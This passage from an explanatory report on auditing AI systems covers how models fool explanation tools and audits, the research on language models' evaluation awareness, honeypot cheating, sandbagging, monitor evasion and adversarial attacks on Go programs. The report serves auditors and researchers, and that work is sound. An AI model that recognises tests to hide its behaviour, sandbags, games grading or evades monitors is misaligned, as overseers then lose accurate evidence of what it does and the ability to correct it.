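|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

With a suitable threshold, the method caught every attack on all three datasets and raised no false alarms. For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 worked. For LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, and results varied by about 0.01 or 0.02 from run to run. Carmichael and Scheirer found this narrow range knowing which models contained attacks, while a real auditor would have to choose a threshold beforehand. The models without an attack were also simple rules based on one feature. The method might well flag a complicated network that contains no attack but behaves oddly on unrealistic inputs.

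They also used the same scores to repair explanations, discarding altered cases with suspicious answers and drawing new cases. Race then reappeared as the main feature on COMPAS. On Communities and Crime, with LIME and one decoy, it rose only to second place.

The method needs realistic cases, which can be hard to obtain, but it does not need many. A tenth of the COMPAS data worked almost as well as the full set, and about 1,000 altered cases were enough for a stable result. Carmichael and Scheirer advise spreading the queries out over time to avoid suspicion. They did not test a model that cheats only occasionally. Kumar and Kasyap (2026) showed in *Crushing the Evidence* that a model can pass this test if the concealment is trained into it, with no separate switch to detect.

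Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiplied each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP value, hoping to combine LIME's resistance to weak detectors with SHAP's more gradual failure. On COMPAS, the combination stayed above 80% accuracy until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. But the detectors in this test had been built to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and Chauhan and colleagues concede that a fair comparison would need a detector built against the combination. Multiplication also fails if an attack pushes race's LIME weight to zero, as in the example above, because the product is then zero whatever its SHAP value.

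Refinements are unlikely to make such tools fully reliable. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that, under natural conditions on the explanation method, someone can always construct data and models for which the method can't distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. The survey presents this as a limit on theoretical guarantees, but still describes explanations as useful in audits.

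### Deception without a test detector

An auditor could have exposed the biased COMPAS model without an explanation tool by querying it on real defendants and comparing its answers by race. A disparity that extreme would be hard for the model's owner to justify. If the disparity is milder, the owner can argue that the model is responding to a legitimate difference between the groups, such as criminal history. An auditor may then use SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributes to the gap.

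*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) studies an audit in which the auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone, but the company, citing privacy, supplies full details for only a sample of people. Without changing the model, the company chooses a sample that makes the sensitive feature look unimportant. In experiments on real data, this reduced the feature's apparent importance by up to 90% while passing statistical tests that compared the sample's outputs with everyone's. On a dataset about income, gender fell from the largest negative contribution to the sixth largest.

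Every person in such a sample is real, so making individual cases more realistic would not help. The tests Laberge and colleagues considered are based on the distribution of outputs, and two samples can have similar outputs while containing quite different people. The auditor should draw the sample, or at least have it drawn at random by someone the owner doesn't control.

The 2021 follow-up by Slack and colleagues includes another trick that works on realistic inputs. It targets *counterfactual explanations*, which show what a person would have to change to get a better decision. For one common algorithm, the size of this change averaged about 35 for both the favoured and disfavoured groups, so the model looked fair. When the researchers added a small, secret modification to the favoured group's inputs, that group's average fell below 2. Here the owner marks the states that the model receives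 in use, as in Srivastava's secret-code example, so an auditor who has only unmarked inputs will see a model that looks fair, however realistic those inputs are.

### From single cases to policies

Researchers already apply these tools to policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes studies that calculate SHAP values for each state in one or more runs. The same weakness applies here, because mixing readings from different states of the warehouse robot can create physically impossible states.

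In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) warn that when SHAP hides parts of a state, it can produce states outside the policy's normal range. Their formula instead averages the policy's output over states the policy visits that match the parts left unhidden. They also distilled each policy from all the states it visited in 1,000 runs, and found that decision trees generally made better copies than linear models.

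This avoids impossible states, but the auditor learns only about behaviour that occurred in the runs. One of the policies Qian and colleagues trained on the video game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its recorded runs, so SHAP found almost no influence for any feature. Similarly, if the robot always drove slowly in the test hall, an explanation of those runs couldn't show what would make it drive fast.

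Realistic test inputs are harder to generate for a policy than for a classifier, because a policy may remember earlier states. The tree generator succeeded on COMPAS with seven features and failed with 100. A robot that receives ten readings ten times a second takes in 6,000 values a minute, and to be realistic, those values have to be consistent with each other and with the robot's actions.

Memory also undermines Carmichael and Scheirer's suggestion that auditors alternate between the neighbourhoods of different cases. The alternation is meant to keep an owner from noticing many similar queries in a row, which are typical of LIME and SHAP. This is sensible for a classifier that judges one applicant at a time, but for a robot, jumping between unrelated situations is itself a sign of an audit, like the shuffled states in Pong.

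Artificial inputs are also harder to use when a policy's actions change later states. A classifier's output does not affect its next input, but if the auditor alters a state in the middle of a recorded run and the robot brakes in response, all the later recorded states are wrong. The auditor then needs a simulator or a real robot to continue the run, and either will introduce its own cues, much as DAgger's states carry traces of the copy's mistakes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) points out that Shapley values applied to a policy explain its individual decisions but not its performance. For example, a robot that turns into a narrow aisle may be obeying every rule at that moment, yet be unable to avoid a person ten seconds later. An explanation of the turn would list the readings that led to it but would not show this danger.

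Auditing a policy is in one respect easier than auditing a model for bias. Bias concerns the reasons for a decision, and auditors test those reasons by changing one feature and keeping the rest, which can produce unrealistic cases. Much of a policy's misconduct is the action itself. An auditor can find out whether the robot drives fast within three metres of a person by recording what it does in real states rather than invented ones.

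## Do AI models recognise tests and change their behaviour?

Engineers designed Volkswagen's test detector and researchers designed the one in the biased COMPAS model, but a language model may acquire one as a by-product of training. *Evaluation awareness* is researchers' term for a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to represent, that it is being tested.

This question covers several claims that need different evidence. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked, and it may also detect the difference without being asked. It may then act differently, possibly to serve an aim such as avoiding retraining. An aim would make the problem harder to fix, because the policy might look for new cues once the auditor had removed the old ones.

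### Telling tests from real use when asked

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of whether models can recognise tests. Nine leading models read 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. This task is usually scored by *AUROC*, the probability that a random test transcript is rated more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Humans did better overall, scoring about 0.92, according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026).

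Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. The wording of the question affected the scores, and a question that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another, so the researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20.

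These scores set a minimum for the total variation distance d between test transcripts and real ones. At any threshold, the share of tests a detector catches can exceed its share of false alarms by at most d. Averaging the best possible catch rate over all false-alarm rates gives AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2, and therefore

d ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

| Who judged the transcripts | AUROC | Minimum distance |
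|---|---|---|
| Weakest models in EvalDetectBench | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Best model in Needham and colleagues, all transcripts | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Best model in EvalDetectBench (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Humans in Needham and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Best model in Needham and colleagues, agents only | 0.95 | 0.68 |

A distance of 0.53 means that a policy could in principle misbehave 53 percentage points more often in use than under test. In practice it would have less information, because the models in these studies judged finished transcripts, while a policy has to act partway through. The real transcripts also came from public collections, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these probably don't match any company's actual traffic.

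Asking the question also alerts the model to the possibility of a test, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. A model could hide its awareness by giving wrong answers.

### What models register when nobody asks

To find out whether a model notices a test when nobody has asked it about one, researchers can read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. They can also train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt.

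In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used both methods on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their probe in four steps.

1. Take 16 pairs of prompts that match in topic, style and length, where one version tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator.
2. Record the activations of one layer at the last token of each prompt.
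3. Subtract the evaluator version from the user version and average the differences over all pairs. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
4. Score any new prompt by how far its activations lie along this direction.

They then scored requests from real ChatGPT users and questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model, which implies a distance of at least 0.23. Reporting the best of dozens of layers somewhat overstates how well the probe works, and some layers scored below chance. But random directions didn't separate the prompts in the same way.

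The models hardly ever mentioned a test. Another model checked 3,000 responses from each of them and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9%. Most of the rest contained only weak or ambiguous hints. The probe also didn't predict which prompts would produce a hint. The rank correlation was below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

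The models may recognise tests without mentioning them, in which case an auditor who reads only their reasoning will miss most of their awareness. Alternatively, the probe may measure something other than awareness.

### Testing, or just the look of a test?

Benchmark questions often look different from ordinary requests (many are multiple-choice, for example), so a probe could separate the two by format alone. Devbunova tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by varying format and purpose independently. Devbunova trained one probe on benchmark questions and casual user requests, as in earlier studies, and a second on the same data plus casual test material and user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions.

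| Prompts | Rated as tests by the usual probe | Rated as tests by the second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test material | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned only the format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely affected it. Both probes also classified every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as real use.

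The second probe looks much better, and Devbunova concludes that it learned the purpose of the prompts. But it could have learned to recognise the source of the casual prompts instead. The casual prompts in the test were all opening lines from a single collection of dialogues, and the probe was trained on other examples from the same collection.

Heidari and colleagues partly avoid the problem, because their 16 pairs differ only in whether they mention a user or an evaluator. But *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows that a direction built from such pairs depends heavily on their wording. Directions agreed far less when they were built from different descriptions of testing than when they were built from the same description and different tasks. The wording even determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware than smaller ones.

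When models are asked directly whether a session is a test, style also affects their answers. Li and colleagues had six models rate how test-like coding sessions from real use seemed. The same six models had produced the sessions. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the least test-like. Which model wrote a session explained 11% of the variation in ratings, when it should have explained none.

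The evidence that models have a general concept of being tested is therefore weaker than it appears from the AUROC figures. This is only mildly reassuring for an audit, because a policy that misbehaves on casual requests and behaves well on multiple-choice questions will pass a multiple-choice audit whether or not it has such a concept. Whether it has one matters more when the auditor tries to fix the problem, since changing the layout removes a layout cue but might not fool a model that can infer a prompt's purpose.

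### Changing the cue and measuring the behaviour

The simplest way to find out whether awareness of a test affects behaviour is to tell a model whether it is being tested and compare its responses. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with a model that outputs a marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker to almost zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under test. The marker makes the change in behaviour easy to measure, but the experiment can't show how often ordinary models change their behaviour in this way.

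peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something similar on two recent Anthropic models. The task was a *honeypot*, a task with a deliberately planted opportunity to cheat. In one version, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
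|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An auditor whose prompts contained such a sentence would still be likely to catch Fable 5.2. At a rate of 7%, 42 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. But the auditor would estimate the rate at about a fifth of the rate without the sentence. The rate in real use could be higher still, because the model may have suspected a test even without the sentence.

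peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the chart shows only the change to the prompt that had seemed most telling in earlier work. The added sentence might also act as a hint to behave well, much as a sign about cameras might affect someone who had never wondered about them.

The same post also reports that, across a benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. peralice's impression was that outside honeypots, Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, the benchmark measured the model's ability to recognise honeypots as well as its honesty.

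### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Telling a model in the prompt that it is being tested may change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to awareness of the test. Some researchers therefore leave the prompt alone and use *activation steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction, such as the one Heidari and colleagues found, to the model's activations while it writes.

Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the evaluation side of the direction and had another model rate from 0 to 3 how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. The average rose by about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points in three of the models. The fourth reacted erratically and often returned nothing. Steering along the direction can therefore affect what a model writes about tests, even though the direction hardly predicts when the model will mention them without steering. The experiment did not measure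 whether the models behaved any better.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) collected chains of thought that mentioned a test. They compared each neuron's activity in the sentences that mentioned the test with its activity in the other sentences. They then ran the model again with the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most fixed at their average from the other sentences. The share of runs that mentioned a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 1.4% or less. Fixing random neurons had little effect.

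In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, refusals of harmful requests fell too. Remarks about a test explained only 4% to 10% of the drop, and refusals also fell in runs without such remarks. The drop therefore does not show that the model refuses partly because it suspects a test, or that it would refuse less in real use.

The neurons are linked to remarks about tests, but their output also contains a component that pushes the model directly towards refusing. When Feng and colleagues preserved this component and kept the rest of the change, about half of the lost refusals came back, while remarks about tests stayed rare. The remaining half or so were lost through other routes, which may include the model's weaker recognition that it is being tested. A steering experiment can thus make a model seem to behave well only when tested, when in fact the researcher has partly disabled its ability to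 refuse.

Another possible flaw in steering is that a model may be able to notice it, and could then treat it as a sign of a test. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect directions added to their activations. The best one detected 95.5% of them, with no false alarms. Because these models were trained for the task, the result doesn't show that ordinary models notice steering.

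It also isn't obvious whether a model that recognises a test will behave better or worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes models that think they are being tested on what they can do from models that think they are being tested on what they will refuse to do. It links the belief that a test concerns capabilities to compliance. A model that takes a harmful request for a test of its knowledge might therefore answer it, and would then look worse in the audit than it is in use. Li and colleagues mention that a model can also behave badly because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

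### What the newest system cards report

Developers increasingly discuss evaluation awareness in *system cards*, their reports on the testing of new models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of the model's remarks about tests rose from 20% to 80% during training. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more such remarks than in earlier models and says that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. It describes the effects on behaviour as modest so far.

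Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable, so the card for Mythos 5.2 is also relevant to peralice's experiment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at its figures. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice.

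| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Taken at face value, this means that awareness influenced the model's choices in more than two fifths of the audit. But cheema fairly objects that the card gives almost no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In many of these transcripts, awareness could have affected only a trivial choice, and a judge's reading of internal evidence can't replace a comparison with the same task in a setting that the model takes to be real.

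OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines *verbalized metagaming* as any reasoning in the chain of thought about how grading, rewards or monitoring work. It becomes *oversight gaming* when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. Auditors need the second category, although it still covers only models that write their reasoning down.

The card also contains a result that is hard to interpret because of evaluation awareness. OpenAI planted honeypots around very difficult hacking exercises. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked them. Astra may be better behaved, and it did better in several other tests. It may also be better at recognising planted targets, as Fable 5.2 seems to be. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero doesn't show that Astra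 would respect every boundary in the real world, and lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment tests.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before Astra's release. Its *Scheming research* page reports no evidence that the model poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models used for comparison. According to Forkast, Apollo also warned that fewer remarks about tests could mean either less awareness of them or awareness that is "less visible to evaluators". Forkast favours the second explanation because the model reasoned about its grading more often than its predecessor did at the same reasoning effort. Evaluators could see that reasoning, so it is poor evidence of hidden awareness.

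### Sandbagging

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test, which hides a model's abilities. The warehouse robot instead hides its normal behaviour, but in both cases the auditor records behaviour that doesn't carry over to use. How worrying a case of sandbagging is depends on whether someone told the model to underperform, trained it to, or did neither.

*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026), which builds on *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), found that prompts can make several models underperform drastically. Van der Weij and colleagues also trained models to hide selected abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The password resembles Srivastava's secret code, since an auditor without it sees only the weaker model.

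*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably distinguish those models from the others. Further training on the test task, even with a single correct example, restored the hidden performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

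OpenAI reports that when it instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade the company's monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without its chain of thought revealing this to them. Auditors have to take this ability into account, but the result doesn't show that the model uses it without being told to.

Apollo Research's GPT-5 tests come closer to the unprompted case. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. This looks like a change in behaviour that serves an aim. But the test scenario created the threat of losing capabilities, and Apollo found that goals in the system prompt strongly influenced how deceptive the model was. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use, where a model usually faces no such threat.

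*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that models that seem to behave strategically may be acting out the misbehaviour they think researchers expect. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, steering with features related to sycophancy (a tendency to please the user) raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Models with extra training in sycophancy also seemed better at detecting signs of a test. One could distinguish the two explanations by changing what the model stands to lose while keeping every sign of a test the same. This should affect the behaviour of a scheming model, whereas a sycophantic model should respond to what the researcher appears to want.

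### Simulated organisms that stopped replicating under test

A test detector can also arise in a system far too simple to have aims or to understand what a test is. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe a case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers. Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations, and wanted to stop mutations from making them replicate faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

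Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs and to replicate quickly in the main environment. Nobody had designed this behaviour. Any mutant that happened to stop replicating on the test inputs survived the test, however fast it replicated elsewhere, and the fastest survivors left the most descendants.

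Ofria then gave the test environment inputs from the same random distribution as the main one. This made the total variation distance between the two input distributions zero, so the organisms could no longer use the inputs to switch their behaviour. Some still passed by using random numbers to decide whether to perform the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed the tasks half the time had a 50% chance of passing its single test, and its offspring could then benefit from the tasks in the main environment.

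One test per mutant was too few to catch this. With ten independent tests, an organism that relied on chance in this way would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of passing them all. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removing organisms that became faster than their ancestors.

### From language models to control policies

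Almost all the recent evidence comes from language models in tests of capability or safety. These experiments show that a model can learn to detect tests without anyone designing it to, and they suggest that this can affect its behaviour. None of them involved a distilled copy of a control policy, so they don't show that such a policy has ever evaded an audit by distillation.

Unlike the warehouse robot's network, language models learn from text that can describe how tests work. According to Feng and colleagues, earlier studies found that such knowledge can make a model refuse more often and score as safer. A small network that has processed only speeds, loads and distances can't infer that a hall full of volunteers in yellow vests is an audit. It can learn to treat yellow vests differently only if vests, or something similar, affected its reward during training.

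Reinforcement learning can create that kind of difference by accident. Feng and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo 3, a family of open models. Remarks about tests were about equally common after the first two stages but much more common after the last, in which the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check. Heidari and colleagues found a similar but smaller increase in the larger of two OLMo models and no clear increase in the smaller one. Li and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about its grading purely from reinforcement learning for capabilities.

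A control policy would most plausibly learn to behave differently under audit the way the simulated organisms did, through repeated selection. Suppose the robot's developer audits the network in the test hall and retrains it after each failure until it passes. Each round removes networks that drive fast near volunteers in the hall and keeps those that slow down there, while the reward for fast deliveries still favours speeding in the warehouse. A few rounds select far less strongly than the thousands of generations the organisms went through. But if the developer includes the audit result in the training reward, every update pushes the network towards passing in the hall, which it can do by slowing down only for yellow vests.

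## Does choosing states cleverly beat drawing them at random?

A developer who retrains the robot's network until it passes in the test hall chooses the final policy after learning which states the auditor uses, and this order greatly affects the chance of detection. Suppose the robot can meet 10,000 states, all equally likely, and the auditor draws 500 at random. A policy that was fixed beforehand and misbehaves in 1% of states has about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of going undetected. But if the developer can change the policy once the 500 states are known, it can misbehave in all the other 9,500 and still match every recorded answer. Carmakers had this advantage because regulators published the emissions test cycle.

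The auditor can catch the change by testing the policy on new random states. If the policy misbehaves in 95% of states, one new query has a 95% chance of exposing it, whereas repeating the old 500 queries would reveal nothing. The order of moves is therefore a problem mainly when people rely on a single audit of a policy for a long time.

### How much the recorded answers leave open

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask how an auditor could choose queries so that the result stays correct even if the company later swaps its model. They call such an audit *manipulation-proof*. They assume that the auditor knows which class of models the company uses, such as linear models, and that the new model must belong to this class and give the same answers to the auditor's queries. They audit the gap between two groups, for example the approval rate for men minus the rate for women.

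Many models may match the record. The auditor needs to know how far apart their gaps can be:

spread = max gap(h) − min gap(h),

where h ranges over all models in the class that match the record. If the spread is at most 2ε, the midpoint between the two extremes is within ε of the true gap, whichever of these models the company ends up using.

Suppose a company has eight loan applicants, four men and four women, and an auditor can query its decisions on four of them. In the first case, the company can use any rule at all. The auditor queries two men and two women, and the company approves one of each, so the estimated gap in approval rates is zero. The company can then approve the other two men and refuse the other two women, so that it approves 75% of men and 25% of women, a gap of 50 percentage points. It can also do the reverse, for a gap of −50. The possible gaps therefore span 100 points,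 down from 200 before the audit.

Now suppose the auditor knows that the company approves everyone above some income, and that the four women have the lowest incomes. This leaves nine possible rules. The auditor can query someone in the middle of the income range, discard the rules that the answer excludes, and repeat with those that remain. Four queries are always enough to identify the rule, so the spread falls to zero. Four random queries would include the applicants just above and just below the cut-off only 21% of the time.

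The reduction in queries can be large in realistic cases too. For linear rules with d features and normally distributed groups, Yan and Zhang show that estimating the gap to within ε takes about d or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten features and an error of one percentage point, that is about 10 queries compared with 10,000.

For other classes, even approximating the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable. Yan and Zhang's practical algorithm looks for two models that match the record but have very different gaps. It then queries applicants whose answers will rule out either one of those models or its current guess.

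### When aiming doesn't help

These savings depend on one answer revealing something about others. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that they disappear if the class contains every possible rule. Their theorem, which they call "No need to aim", gives the spread after any audit as

2 − (audited share of group 1 + audited share of group 0).

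The proof works because each answer then fixes the model's output for only one applicant. Among the rules that match the answers, one approves every unaudited member of group 1 and refuses every unaudited member of group 0, and another does the opposite. These two rules have the most extreme gaps, and the difference between their gaps depends only on how many members of each group the auditor queried. A random draw with the same number from each group leaves the same difference, so it doesn't matter which individuals the auditor picks or whether later queries depend on earlier answers.

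If the 10,000 states are divided into two equal groups, 500 queries reduce the spread from 2 to 1.9. By the same reasoning, after 500 clean answers, the rate of misconduct across all 10,000 states could be anything from 0% to 95%.

An auditor who doesn't know the model class has to treat every rule as possible, so the theorem also covers that case. Requiring the policy to act similarly in similar states, as robust cleanness does, would restrict the class, and the auditor would learn more about nearby states from each answer.

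Real model classes can't fit every possible set of answers, so Godinot and colleagues also consider classes that can fit any record up to a certain size and still be accurate elsewhere, as many large networks can. For these they prove a minimum spread that again depends only on the group shares. They conclude that random sampling is as good as any other method here too, but the minimum doesn't quite establish this, because a cleverly chosen sample might get closer to it than a random one.

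They also tried a toy model that memorises answers to some of 1,000 inputs and refuses the rest. The best possible choice of 100 queries did no better than a random one once the model could memorise more than 70% of the inputs.

### Flexible models are easier to manipulate

Godinot and colleagues then tested linear models, small neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees (which add up the predictions of many small trees) with about 500 settings. They used data on students, defendants and incomes, and audited a random 10% of each dataset. They measured a model class's *capacity* by how well it could fit random labels.

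The spread grew with capacity on all three datasets. It came close to 2 for the most flexible classes on the student and income data, but the effect was weaker on COMPAS. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best had low capacity and a spread near zero, so an honest company would probably choose a model that is easy to audit.

A dishonest company could choose the settings with the largest spread instead. This usually reduced the accuracy of the most accurate model with those settings by less than 1%. A discriminatory model with the same settings would presumably lose more accuracy.

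Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company can widen a gap after an audit. Let N be the number of decisions that would widen the gap if reversed, B the number of queries, and s the size of each of two equal groups. Even if the auditor spends every query on one of those N decisions, the company can still widen the gap by

(N − B)/s.

If half of 5,000 men and half of 5,000 women are approved, N is 5,000. After an audit of 500, the gap can still grow from zero to 90 percentage points.

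In experiments with linear models and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found that auditing cases close to the boundary between approval and refusal left the company less room than random audits did, especially with neural networks. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the company had to use a particular kind of model. But their procedure picks the audit set by first sorting the whole dataset by the model's decisions, which a real auditor with 500 queries wouldn't have.

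All these results assume that the owner's answers are consistent. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) instead considers an owner who starts falsifying answers when the auditor's running estimate looks bad. Its method compares members of different groups without reconstructing the model, and it tolerates falsification as long as the probability of altering each comparison stays below one half. An owner who completely controls the replies has no reason to keep the probability that low.

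The results also concern averages over a whole population. Finding a single dangerous failure in a fixed policy is a different problem, and choosing states cleverly can make it much easier.

### Learning where a policy fails

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in two kinds of simulated agent, one that drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and one that controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so the researchers couldn't collect enough falls to learn what caused them.

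They got around this by using records from training, when earlier versions of the agent failed more often. The search has three steps.

1. Train a network on those records to predict the probability of failure from the starting state and the stage of training.
2. Draw many starting states from the normal distribution and pick the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
3. Run the final agent from that state, and repeat with new draws until it fails.

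The predictor also helps estimate how often the agent fails. The auditor oversamples risky states and then corrects for this, a technique called *importance sampling*. If p(s) is how often state s occurs in use and q(s) is how often the auditor samples it, the auditor weights each failure by p(s)/q(s).

Suppose the warehouse robot is near a person in 2% of states and speeds in 5% of those, so it misbehaves in 0.1% of states overall. A random sample of 1,000 states contains one case on average, and none 37% of the time. If the auditor draws half of the sample from states near people, the sample contains about 25 cases. Weighting each case by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 corrects for the oversampling, so the estimate is 25 × 0.04/1,000 = 0.1%, which matches the true rate.

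The table shows what Uesato and colleagues achieved. The figures for the first failure are medians over five agents.

| Task | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the driving failure rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |

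For the median agent, choosing states cleverly took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to produce a failure in driving, and 3,100 times fewer in the humanoid task. Randomly testing the humanoid for as many episodes as it was trained on would still have had more than a 5% chance of finding no failures.

The method works only if the final agent's failures resemble those of earlier versions. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at worst requires twice as much testing as random tests alone. They also tried replaying the situations that had caused failures in training. This often found failures faster than random testing, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations and still failed in others.

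### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

A search can also create states that ordinary use would hardly ever produce. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

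The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second attacker learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the attackers lost to human amateurs, so they had found specific weaknesses in KataGo rather than become strong players.

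KataGo learned by playing against itself, and that practice did not remove the weakness. Random samples of normal games would presumably have missed it too. But the 97% figure comes from games against an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, so it doesn't show how often KataGo blunders in ordinary games. An auditor who finds a failure this way still has to determine whether the policy would reach such a state in real use.

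*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of games against it. The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at one superhuman setting. The third defence, switching KataGo to a different type of neural network, didn't help either.

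If auditors reuse a list of known failures, a policy that passes may have learned to handle only those states, so they need to search for failures again in every new version.

### Rare outputs of language models

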